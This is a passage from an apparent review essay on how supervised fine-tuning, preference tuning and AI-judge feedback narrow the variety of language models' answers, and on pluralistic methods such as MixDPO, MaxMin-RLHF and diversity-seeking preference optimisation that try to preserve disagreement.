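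The researchers also held a poetry contest. The untuned model's entry on coffee described adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the two tuned models' entries began with the aroma. People compared pairs of poems on four topics. On every topic, the untuned model wrote the most original poem and a tuned model wrote the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08.

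If the people who rate chatbots have similar tastes, tuning a model on their choices would do little to reward originality. The poetry contest had only 15 poems on each of four topics, and the untuned model's poem was the overall favourite on one of them. The contest also can't show whether the tuned models were unable to write original poems, because the prompt asked only for four lines on the topic.

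### Getting the variety back

The problem with random choices, at least, is easy to fix. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string first and then use it to work out a choice. To choose between rock, paper and scissors, a model might write "k7Q" and add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107, 55 and 81) to get 243. Dividing by 3 leaves no remainder, so it plays the first option, rock. A model may favour certain characters, but over a long string the bias largely cancels out.

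With this prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could choose among nine words in given proportions almost as accurately as a computer's random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, it roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, but it lost when simply told to play at random.

The method also helped with open-ended requests, such as suggesting names or writing something creative. Of eight separate replies to the same request, an average of 6.2 were distinct, compared with 4.7 when the prompt just asked for a diverse answer. Rewording the request each time gave 5.6, so this simpler approach achieved much of the gain. The replies also scored higher for usefulness.

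Like verbalized sampling, this method shows that a tuned model can produce far more variety than it does by default. The method probably depends on other abilities that training has strengthened, since the model has to invent a procedure and do the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters often could not do this. They also advise against using the method for questions with one right answer, so it is unlikely to help when a model has settled on the wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

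### What tuning adds

An untuned model's wider range is often hard to use. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, fewer than 3% of the untuned model's answers were in a valid format, and it solved 22.8% of the problems in 256 attempts. That figure rose to 59.6% early in training, then fell to 38.5% by the end. The later training therefore narrowed what the model could do, but the final model still solved more problems than the untuned one.

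Preference tuning also has benefits that a count of distinct answers doesn't measure. The tuned model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment gave less varied summaries but performed better on new kinds of input. And most people ask a chatbot a question only once, so they benefit from a higher chance of a good first answer.

Heavily tuned models have also done highly original work. In 2026 they solved some famous open problems in mathematics, so tuning evidently didn't take away their ability to find new proofs. They may still have lost other methods, and to find out, researchers would have to compare them with the same models before tuning.

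### Where the missing variety would cost something

Repeated sampling is the clearest case, if there is a way to check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 200 times and keep the one program that passes. Someone who wants advice about a job offer has no such test, so one right answer among 200 is of little use, and how well the model does on a single attempt matters more.

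Teams of agents face a related problem if they are copies of one model. If 20 copies work separately on the geometry problem and each has a 1.7% chance of trying coordinates, there is a 71% chance that none of them does. If each had a 40% chance of trying coordinates, that figure would fall to about one in 27,000. A coordinator could avoid this problem by assigning each agent a different method. Zhou and Li did something similar when they spread a model's attempts evenly over the workable first steps, which raised the share of solutions it found by 7.7 percentage points for the same amount of text. But a program had listed the workable steps for them, and nobody has such a list for an open research problem.

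In brainstorming, narrowing mostly harms groups of users. One person who asks for ten slogans can reject the dull ones and ask again. If a hundred small businesses each ask once, they may all get similar slogans without knowing it. A better prompt would help, but only if they realise they need one.

Rare styles and less widely spoken languages are at risk for a different reason, which is that average scores can hide a serious loss. Suppose 1% of requests are in a particular language, and tuning cuts the success rate on them from 80% to 40%. That lowers the overall average by 0.4 percentage points, and a one-point gain on all other requests would more than offset it. None of these experiments on mathematics, games and poems tested for such a loss. To detect one, a developer would have to score each language and style separately before and after tuning. The developer would also have to ask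 the tuned model for the rare style by name, since it may still be able to write it.

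## How much narrowing happens without human raters?

Human raters can't have caused narrowing that happened before their judgments entered training. Some developers of open models publish versions saved after each stage of training: learning to predict text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. Researchers can give each version the same prompts and see at which stage the answers become less varied. Many developers also use AI models as raters, so a model can go through preference tuning without any person comparing its answers.

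### Following one model through training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Two lines of versions, Think and Instruct, descend from the same untuned model. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. The team then measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were.

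In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the untuned model's diversity, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the Instruct line, the same three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points. Both lines ended with a little over a third of the original diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the example answers. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote Think's 2.3 million examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Instruct started from the Think version that had just been through supervised fine-tuning. Training on its more varied examples restored about 24 of the 62 lost points, and preference tuning then removed nearly all of that gain. This is a strong hint that the examples matter, but the two sets also differed in other ways. For instance, Instruct's examples left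 out the written reasoning. Nobody has yet varied only the number of models writing the examples.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the team remeasured diversity among only the correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Stories have no correct answers, but an AI judge compared their quality. It preferred the fully trained models' stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, although their variety had fallen by 63%.

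Six other versions went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. They kept 93% of the original diversity on average. But they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so they may have stayed diverse partly because they had learned less.

### Do other measurements agree?

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety without embeddings. They had an untuned model read ten answers to the same request, one after another. If the answers are alike, the model can easily predict the last one. Their score is how unpredictable the last answer still is, multiplied by a measure of how plausible the answers are, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety.

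On general requests, OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, scored 0.481 before tuning, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the drop therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they allow many answers, that share was a little under two-thirds.

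*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the contrary finding, that DPO and not supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. Liu asked a model called Zephyr questions from TruthfulQA ten times each and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. That share was zero before tuning, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. This measure detects only total collapse, so a drop from nine different answers to two would not change it.

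That is probably not the whole explanation, because Liu also measured entropy, which is how widely each version spread its probability across possible next words. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 during DPO, so DPO again accounted for more of the drop. But Zephyr's developers used GPT-4's preferences for that stage, so DPO had this effect without human raters.

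The training recipe also matters. On the same count of single-answer questions, Liu found only 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model after DPO and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 1.0% before tuning and 28.5% after, but that comparison didn't include the stages in between.

### Drawing a number at random

For some requests, we know how varied the answers should be. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 5, each number should come up a fifth of the time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for such a number in 200 separate calls, and it gave the same one 94.3% of the time.

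The model didn't follow uneven odds either. When the researchers asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always answered A, and when they swapped the odds, it always answered B. So it used the odds only to pick the likelier option. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

The same model could describe these distributions almost perfectly, so, as with verbalized sampling, tuning had not removed the knowledge. The researchers scored the model by adding up the differences between each option's correct share and its actual share, then halving the total. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70% of the time scores (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.3. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed examples or probabilities in a single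 reply.

Jang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three small open models with their untuned versions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. According to public descriptions, the Mistral model was tuned by supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the problem can evidently arise without raters of any kind.

More training doesn't cause narrowing by itself, either. A version of Qwen trained on trillions more words and pieces of code, but no instructions with example answers, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the 0.203 of the model it started from. In OLMo 2, by contrast, every stage that trained the model to follow instructions or score well with a judge raised the error, from 0.236 before tuning to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

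A more varied pool of raters probably wouldn't have prevented this. A rater who sees the number 42 can't tell whether the model picked it at random or gives it to everyone. Raters usually compare only two answers at a time, and they would need to see many together to judge how varied a model's answers are.

### The effect of the chat template

When someone writes to a chatbot, the software wraps the message in a chat template, a set of hidden labels that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that these templates substantially reduce the variety of tuned models' writing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave 14 models Jiang and colleagues' request for a metaphor about time. Rivers and weavers again dominated the answers with the template, but mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows also appeared when it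 was removed.

The template is probably a trigger rather than a separate cause. Tuned models learned their habits with the template in place, so removing it may let them return to how they wrote before tuning. The finding still complicates the comparison of stages, because Khoriaty and colleagues gave the untuned model bare text and gave the later versions prompts in their templates. Part of the large drop they found at supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from the template.

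To avoid this problem, Jang's team kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved the model's weights from the untuned OLMo 2 towards the supervised fine-tuned version. The error rose from 0.236 to 0.317, and to 0.410 when they continued past the released version by a quarter of the distance. Since the prompt never changed, the change in weights must have caused the increase.

### One judge for every comparison

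If a uniform pool of raters narrows a model, the effect should be clearest with AI feedback, because a single model can supply every judgment. The best-known early version of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developers write a set of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers and trains on the results. Next, it produces pairs of new answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. The judge's choices replace human comparisons in the training that follows. More recently, Lambert explains, developers have also used AI judges to score answers against written rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

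*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the absence of disagreement as one strength of AI feedback, and describes the process as passing on the judge's idea of quality. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) is more guarded, describing AI feedback as less noisy but more biased than human feedback, which people often call "high-noise, low-bias".

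Removing the noise reduces output diversity, because the data then contain no disagreement to limit the gap between two answers' scores. But when β is small, the less popular answer nearly disappears even with human raters, so replacing them with an AI judge should matter most when β is large or when the judge's preferences differ from the majority's.

AI judges have biases of their own. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) list 12 in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, including preferences for length, confident wording, attractive formatting and citations. One of their examples is an answer that says 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cites an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. When they altered answers from HelpSteer3 to introduce such features, they found significant biases, although some judges were much more susceptible than others. People have some of the same biases, but a single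 judge's bias can affect every label in a dataset, unlike a bias that only one rater in ten has.

None of these studies ran the obvious experiment, which is to tune two copies of the same model on the same candidate answers, one using people's choices and the other using an AI judge's, and compare the variety of the results. Researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback on quality, and AI feedback often does about as well as human feedback.

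### Would several judges be better?

A developer could use a panel of AI judges from different companies. How much this would help depends on how often the judges agree for the same reasons.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked trained staff and members of the public to judge 209 pairs of answers, and the two groups agreed on 70%. The team then tested an AI judge based mainly on GPT-4 on a different set of 85 examples, picked mostly because the staff and the public disagreed about them. The AI judge matched the staff 64% of the time and the public 44% of the time. These figures show that it tended to side with the staff in disputes, but not how often it would agree with either group on ordinary pairs.

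For newer models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, the judges were right 92% of the time on average. On a set of comparisons about safety, they matched the reference labels only 71% of the time. Their mistakes also overlapped heavily, with an average correlation (ρ) of 0.56 on the first set and 0.60 on the second. The formula for raters who share errors gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

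effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Among the strongest models, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with older models. Nine AI judges from seven developers decided how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on three of these datasets, and 2.0 on RewardBench. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison may favor the human panels, because people's own majority defined the right answer and the estimate treated them as interchangeable. Even so, a developer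 who replaces ten human raters with nine AI models probably gets less independent judgment than you would expect from the panel sizes.

Models can make the same mistakes and still have different preferences, however. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated queries, but they differed from model to model. Even Llama models of different sizes rarely agreed on the top five. Changing the model altered the answers more than changing the description of the traveller did. Few developers train chatbots to prefer particular airports, so this may be a subject on which nothing has made the models' answers more alike. The result still counts against the idea that all large models share one set of preferences.

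Preference tuning also doesn't seem to explain why judges make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues used GRPO to train three small models to judge answers, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

### Learning from another model's answers

Imitation could more simply explain some of the similarity between models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce patterns as often as they appear in its training examples. Suppose a popular chatbot names the heroine Elara in 40% of its stories, and two companies train models on those stories. If both models learn perfectly, each will also use the name in 40% of its stories. This can happen even if the companies share no raters and neither model has seen the other's answers.

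Copying could therefore cause some of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found between different developers' models. We don't know how much, because most developers don't publish their training examples, and the models also learned from much of the same public text. Preference tuning can also make models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and found that the two models became more similar during DPO, after supervised fine-tuning.

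Training on examples doesn't necessarily narrow a model. Instruct's gain from its broader set is consistent with *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, where supervised fine-tuning could either raise or lower diversity. Examples from thousands of human writers might preserve more of the original variety than examples from two related models, but they would cost far more and might contain more mistakes.

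### Dividing up the loss

The table shows the results from Karouzos and colleagues, Khoriaty and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Liu as shares of the total loss of variety. A negative share means the stage restored some variety.

| Model and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, embeddings | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, embeddings | 58% | 35% | 8% |
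| OLMo 2, surprise at the last answer | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, error in drawing at stated odds | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Zephyr, entropy over the next word | 30% | 70% | not used |

In three of the five rows, most of the loss came before the model had learned from any preference comparisons. The same was true of the Tülu 3 poems that Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured. Raters' choices during preference tuning therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss in those models. The two OLMo 2 rows differ so much that no single percentage would fairly summarize even that one model family.

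The order of the stages also makes preference tuning seem to remove less variety, because supervised fine-tuning comes first and has more to remove. In Instruct, supervised fine-tuning left 62% of the original diversity. Preference tuning then removed 23 points, or 37% of what was left, which is close to the 38% that supervised fine-tuning removed. Since each version builds on the one before, nobody knows how much variety DPO would have removed from a model that had not already lost some.

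Human raters must directly account for less of the narrowing than the preference-tuning column shows, because GPT models judged some of Instruct's pairs and supplied Zephyr's preferences. A small β can also remove a minority's favourite answer even when raters barely agree. Agreement among people could therefore account for close to none of the narrowing in these models.

But raters may have indirectly caused some of the loss in the first column. GPT-4 had been through RLHF before other developers used its answers for supervised fine-tuning, so a model that learns to imitate GPT-4 can pick up the preferences of OpenAI's raters.

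Researchers could separate these influences by training four versions of one model. Two would learn from examples that people wrote and two from examples that a chatbot wrote. Within each pair, one would then learn from human comparisons and the other from an AI judge's. The version trained only on human examples and comparisons would show how much these narrow a model on their own.

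## Does feedback from deliberately varied sources widen a model?

Much of the narrowing happens before raters compare answers, but developers can still work against it when they collect comparisons. The usual proposal is to gather judgments from people who differ, then train on those judgments in a way that keeps the differences.

### What advocates of disagreement argue

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers often suppress relevant disagreement without a good reason, and call the result "perspectival homogenization". Its causes include majority voting, choosing similar raters, and publishing only the combined labels.

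Their main argument is that disagreement can improve accuracy, so it can be useful even when a question has a right answer. People with different backgrounds tend to know different things and make different mistakes, and people who expect others to disagree prepare better and look harder for evidence. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that an attacker could combine a model's answer with other datasets to expose private information. The other evaluators don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard the one correct judgment.

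This argument doesn't fully apply to preference rating. Fazelpour and Fleisher think many of the benefits come from people exchanging reasons, but raters usually work alone and only record a choice. Recruiting more varied raters to work the same way would not be enough. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking raters to explain their choices, perhaps in response to someone who disagrees. Even then, a model's answers might not become more varied. If the evaluator convinces the others about the privacy risk, the group will end up agreeing.

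Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, are more concerned with what the finished model does. They describe three kinds of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a particular viewpoint when someone asks it to.
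- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of the population holds an opinion, the model expresses it 30% of the time.

A model can have one kind of pluralism without another. An Overton-pluralistic model may give the same overview of opinions every time. A distributional model's answers vary a lot, but a user who asks once gets a single opinion, picked at random. Answering this way is useful for simulating a survey but unhelpful to someone who wants advice.

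Sorensen and colleagues tested how tuning affects distributional pluralism by comparing models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers. Their measure is 0 when a model gives each answer as often as people do. For one Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 afterwards. Almost every model they tested was further from people's answers after tuning. These comparisons cover all the training after text prediction, so they can't show how much of the change came from raters.

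*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that long answers often already include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

### How a divided pool can still produce one answer

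Suppose raters come from two equally large groups, and each group values three answers as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

C is nobody's first choice, but it has the highest average. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.05, the ideal tuned model gives C exp(0.2 ÷ 0.05), or about 55, times as often as A or B. C then makes up about 96% of the output, even though the raters are as divided as possible about A and B.

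C is also a reasonable choice if everyone has to get the same answer, because it gives each group 0.7, while an even mix of A and B gives each group 0.5 on average. However, with C people lose the chance to get their favourite.

The reward model is trained only on raters' comparisons, not on these values. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, C beats A about 55% of the time, and the reward model scores C 0.19 higher, close to the true difference of 0.2. But if raters always pick the answer they value more, they split evenly on every pair, and all three answers get the same score. The scores therefore depend on how consistent raters are as well as on what they like.

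Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This voting rule, called the Borda count, can give too little weight to strong preferences. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Suppose that including information about grants for poorer students is worth −0.1 to each of the 80% of customers it slightly annoys, and 1 to each of the other 20%. Including it is then worth 0.12 per customer on average, but if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, 80% will vote against it.

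Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) describe "mediocrity promotion" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but DPO favours them because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two lengths.

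In this example, the better policy is also less varied. At β = 0.05, the ideal formula gives DPO's model 39% medium summaries and 30% each of short and long. The better policy, tuned on the true averages, would write almost no medium summaries. A method can therefore please people more without varying the output more, and vice versa.

The choice of candidate answers can also change the result. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of those questions, the Borda ranking could change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others, even if nobody's preferences changed.

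### Recording disagreement in labels and scores

A simple remedy is to use graded labels. If seven out of ten raters choose A, the developer trains the reward model to predict a 70% chance that A wins, rather than a certain win. Ideally, the model would learn the same predictions from this label as from all ten individual votes. Training on individual votes made reward models less confident but hardly any better at recognising when raters disagree.

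Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead use the votes to set a margin:

margin = |votes for A − n ÷ 2| ÷ (n ÷ 2)

With ten votes, a unanimous result gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and a tie gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before computing the loss, so it pushes the chosen answer's score further above the other's when the votes agree.

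The team had only one human judgment for most pairs, so they had a Llama model simulate ten more. They tested the reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. The correlation between its predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. The gain is small, and ten samples from one model may differ much less than ten people would. The formula also ignores which answer the simulated votes favoured, so if the human rater chose B and all ten simulated votes went to A, training would push B up harder.

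Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores. One version of their reward model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread:

chance that A beats B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's average score is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, that falls to 64%. The model can therefore fit a split vote by using larger standard deviations, without moving the average scores closer together.

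The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's early comparisons, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They removed the labels that showed which standard each rater had used. For the combined data, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in the predicted scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. So the method detected that the combined data followed more than one standard.

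They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their score ranges, which penalises any answer that some raters might strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Another version of the new method reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

That is a good result for safety, but the same rule could make a model narrower. In the two-group example, the lowest score is 0 for both A and B and 0.7 for C, so C's share would rise from 96% to practically 100%. Knowing where raters disagree helps preserve variety only if the developer uses the information for that purpose.

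MixDPO, from Imai and colleagues, assumes that raters differ in how strongly they feel. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number for how sharply raters distinguish better answers from worse ones. MixDPO learns a distribution for this number, s, and averages over it:

chance of the observed choice = average over s of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × gap))

The gap here is the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability during tuning minus the increase in the rejected answer's. A choice that contradicts what the model has learned so far may come from someone with a weak preference, so it changes the model less than it would under DPO.

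On PRISM, GPT-4 Turbo compared a small model's answers before and after preference tuning. It preferred the tuned answers 51% of the time with DPO, and 60% or 62% with MixDPO, depending on the assumed distribution. On Anthropic's data, it preferred them 69% of the time with DPO, compared with 72% under one MixDPO distribution and 58% under the other. Training with MixDPO took only 2% to 10% longer than with DPO.

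MixDPO also fitted the choices of different demographic groups in PRISM better than DPO did. However, it assumes that everyone ranks the answers in the same order, so it can represent groups that differ in how strongly they prefer answer A to answer B, but not groups that disagree about which is better.

### Changing whose preferences count

Shirali and colleagues want to maximise the average value users get from a model, giving equal weight to equally common types of user. They prove that anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Recording which judgments came from the same person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much people differ.

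If one rater of each type judges every pair, DPO can find the exact solution by keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the two-group example, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula will both choose C over A 28.4% of the time and both choose A 19.1% of the time. The ratio is 1.49, or exp(0.4), and 0.4 is the sum of C's leads over A in the two groups (−0.3 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 2). DPO can therefore recover the groups' total preference from the unanimous pairs.

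Unlike the usual filters for agreement, this method gives each type one representative, however small the type's share of the rater pool, and counts a pair only if all the representatives agree. But even with two types, more than half of the comparisons between A and C would go unused. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that finds the right solution must discard every disputed pair.

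They tested the method on a Llama model with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length conversations. The tuned model's ranking matched the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they avoided the waste by redrawing the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which a developer could hardly do with real people.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to protect the group that a model serves worst. Their algorithm sorts raters into groups by their choices, and trains a reward model for each group. It then looks for the tuned model that maximises:

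lowest value across groups of (average reward for the group − β × average log-ratio to the reference model)

In one experiment with film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF made the text positive but not short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method served both groups better than existing ones did. But a review can be both positive and short, so a model could satisfy everyone without varying its answers.

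In the two-group example, this method would still produce C about 96% of the time, because C is the best compromise. It would preserve more variety if there were no good compromise and one group were larger. Suppose both groups value C at 0.4, and group 1 makes up 60% of raters. Maximising the average would then produce A 96% of the time, while protecting the worst-served group would produce A and B about 47% of the time each.

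Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't show which group is worst served. If we add 5 to every value in group 1, its members will make the same choices. But group 2 will seem worse off whichever answer the model gives, so the method will choose group 2's favourite, B, almost every time. Before using the method, a developer has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

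Another option is to stop giving everyone the same mix of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that adapts to information about the user, such as settings or saved preferences. In the two-group example, it could give A to group 1 and B to group 2, so everyone would get their favourite. Groups can overlap, and although ten groups could produce as many as 1,024 combinations, the method doesn't need separate training data for each one.

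Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Their method gave the worst-served group about 93% of the satisfaction that the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it, compared with about 78% for a method that ignored groups. A model trained with their method covers more tastes across the population, but it may still give each person the same answer every time.

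### Rewarding answers that are both good and rare

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) targets output diversity directly, without relying on varied raters. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a simple check scores them. The most unusual high-scoring answer becomes the preferred answer and the least unusual low-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The model is then trained on this pair as in DPO.

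Suppose a model writes 16 stories, and three of the best four are about a woman who vanishes, while the other is about a DJ. Ordinary DPO might pair the top-scoring story, about the vanishing woman, with the worst of the 16. The new method would choose the DJ story, even if it scored slightly lower, and reject the most commonplace bad story. It aims to make all good answers about equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' change to the reward has the same aim but adjusts scores instead of selecting pairs.

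The effect depends heavily on which answers count as good. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes a version that takes candidates from the top and bottom quarters. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.5 on the average score would keep all three answers, while a threshold of 0.6 would keep only C. A minority's favourite can therefore fail the quality test before its rarity is considered. The effect also depends on how "unusual" is defined. The original method used the answer's log-probability, which tends to be lower for longer text, so without a correction for length it could favour long answers over original ones.

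The table shows what the researchers tested in each case.

| Method | What they measured | Kind of breadth measured |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from votes (Padmakumar and colleagues) | Match with estimated votes | None |
| Ranges of scores (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Hidden disagreement, resistance to harmful prompts | None |
| MixDPO (Imai and colleagues) | Win rates, fit to groups' choices | Viewpoint coverage, indirectly |
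| Average across types (Shirali and colleagues) | Match with the average preference | None |
| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) | How well the model served each group | Viewpoint coverage, indirectly |
| Group-aware answers (Brodkey and colleagues) | Satisfaction of each group | Viewpoint coverage, indirectly |
| *Diverse Preference Optimization* | Quality and variety of answers | Output diversity |

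None of these studies tested the range of things a model can do. Nor did any measure whether a model trained on feedback from a varied pool gives more varied answers than one trained on a uniform pool.

### Objections to varied feedback

Many questions should get the same answer every time. A chatbot that matched public opinion would sometimes repeat popular errors about vaccines, and one that tried to show every side could make a fringe view look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They would limit a model to reasonable answers and perhaps have it state how much support each one has. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend giving equal space to equally well-justified views, except where there is a justified consensus. Someone still has to decide which questions are open, and a varied pool of raters can't decide that by voting.

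Some decisions have to be the same for everybody, such as what a chatbot must refuse. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, where the majority's ruling is binding but dissenting judges publish their reasons. A developer could likewise enforce one rule and keep a record of the objections to it. Varied feedback would then improve the rule without making the model's behaviour less predictable.

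A second worry is that developers will treat careless ratings as a minority viewpoint. The methods above don't solve this. The range of scores in Siththaranjan and colleagues' method widens when raters hold different values, but also when they are tired or confused. Xu and colleagues admit that separating error from real variation is still hard in practice. Repeating questions identifies only raters who contradict themselves. Written reasons would also help with consistently mistaken raters, since a developer could give less weight to a judgment based on a bad argument.

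Some methods are much harder to put into practice than others. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the expense of building several reward models. Discussions between raters also take time and can cause friction. But developers who already collect several judgments per pair can keep them with almost no extra work, and Nvidia has released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2. Recording an anonymous ID number for each rater is also easy, and is enough for Shirali and colleagues' partial correction.

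Sorting people into groups risks stereotyping them. A model that adapts to "older women" or "Indian users" may give them a caricature of what they want, and demographic categories predict individual preferences poorly. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that members of a marginalised group gain expertise on the harms it faces by thinking about those harms together and resisting them, not just by belonging to the group. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations rather than just filling a quota. For personal taste, a developer can avoid much of the stereotyping by letting users say what they want.

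The last objection comes from the theory of voting. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average satisfaction a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They assume that people value each answer between 0 and 1, and that t measures how reliably they choose the one they value more. If each rater judges one pair, then for any method there are cases where the best possible average is at least this many times what the method achieves:

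(t ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−t)) ÷ (1 − exp(−t))

At t = 1, the ratio is 1.08, so the loss is small. At t = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The ratio is then 2.5, so in the worst case the model delivers only about 39% of the satisfaction it could have. More data doesn't help, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. More reliable raters make the problem worse, because it is harder to infer from their choices how strongly they feel.

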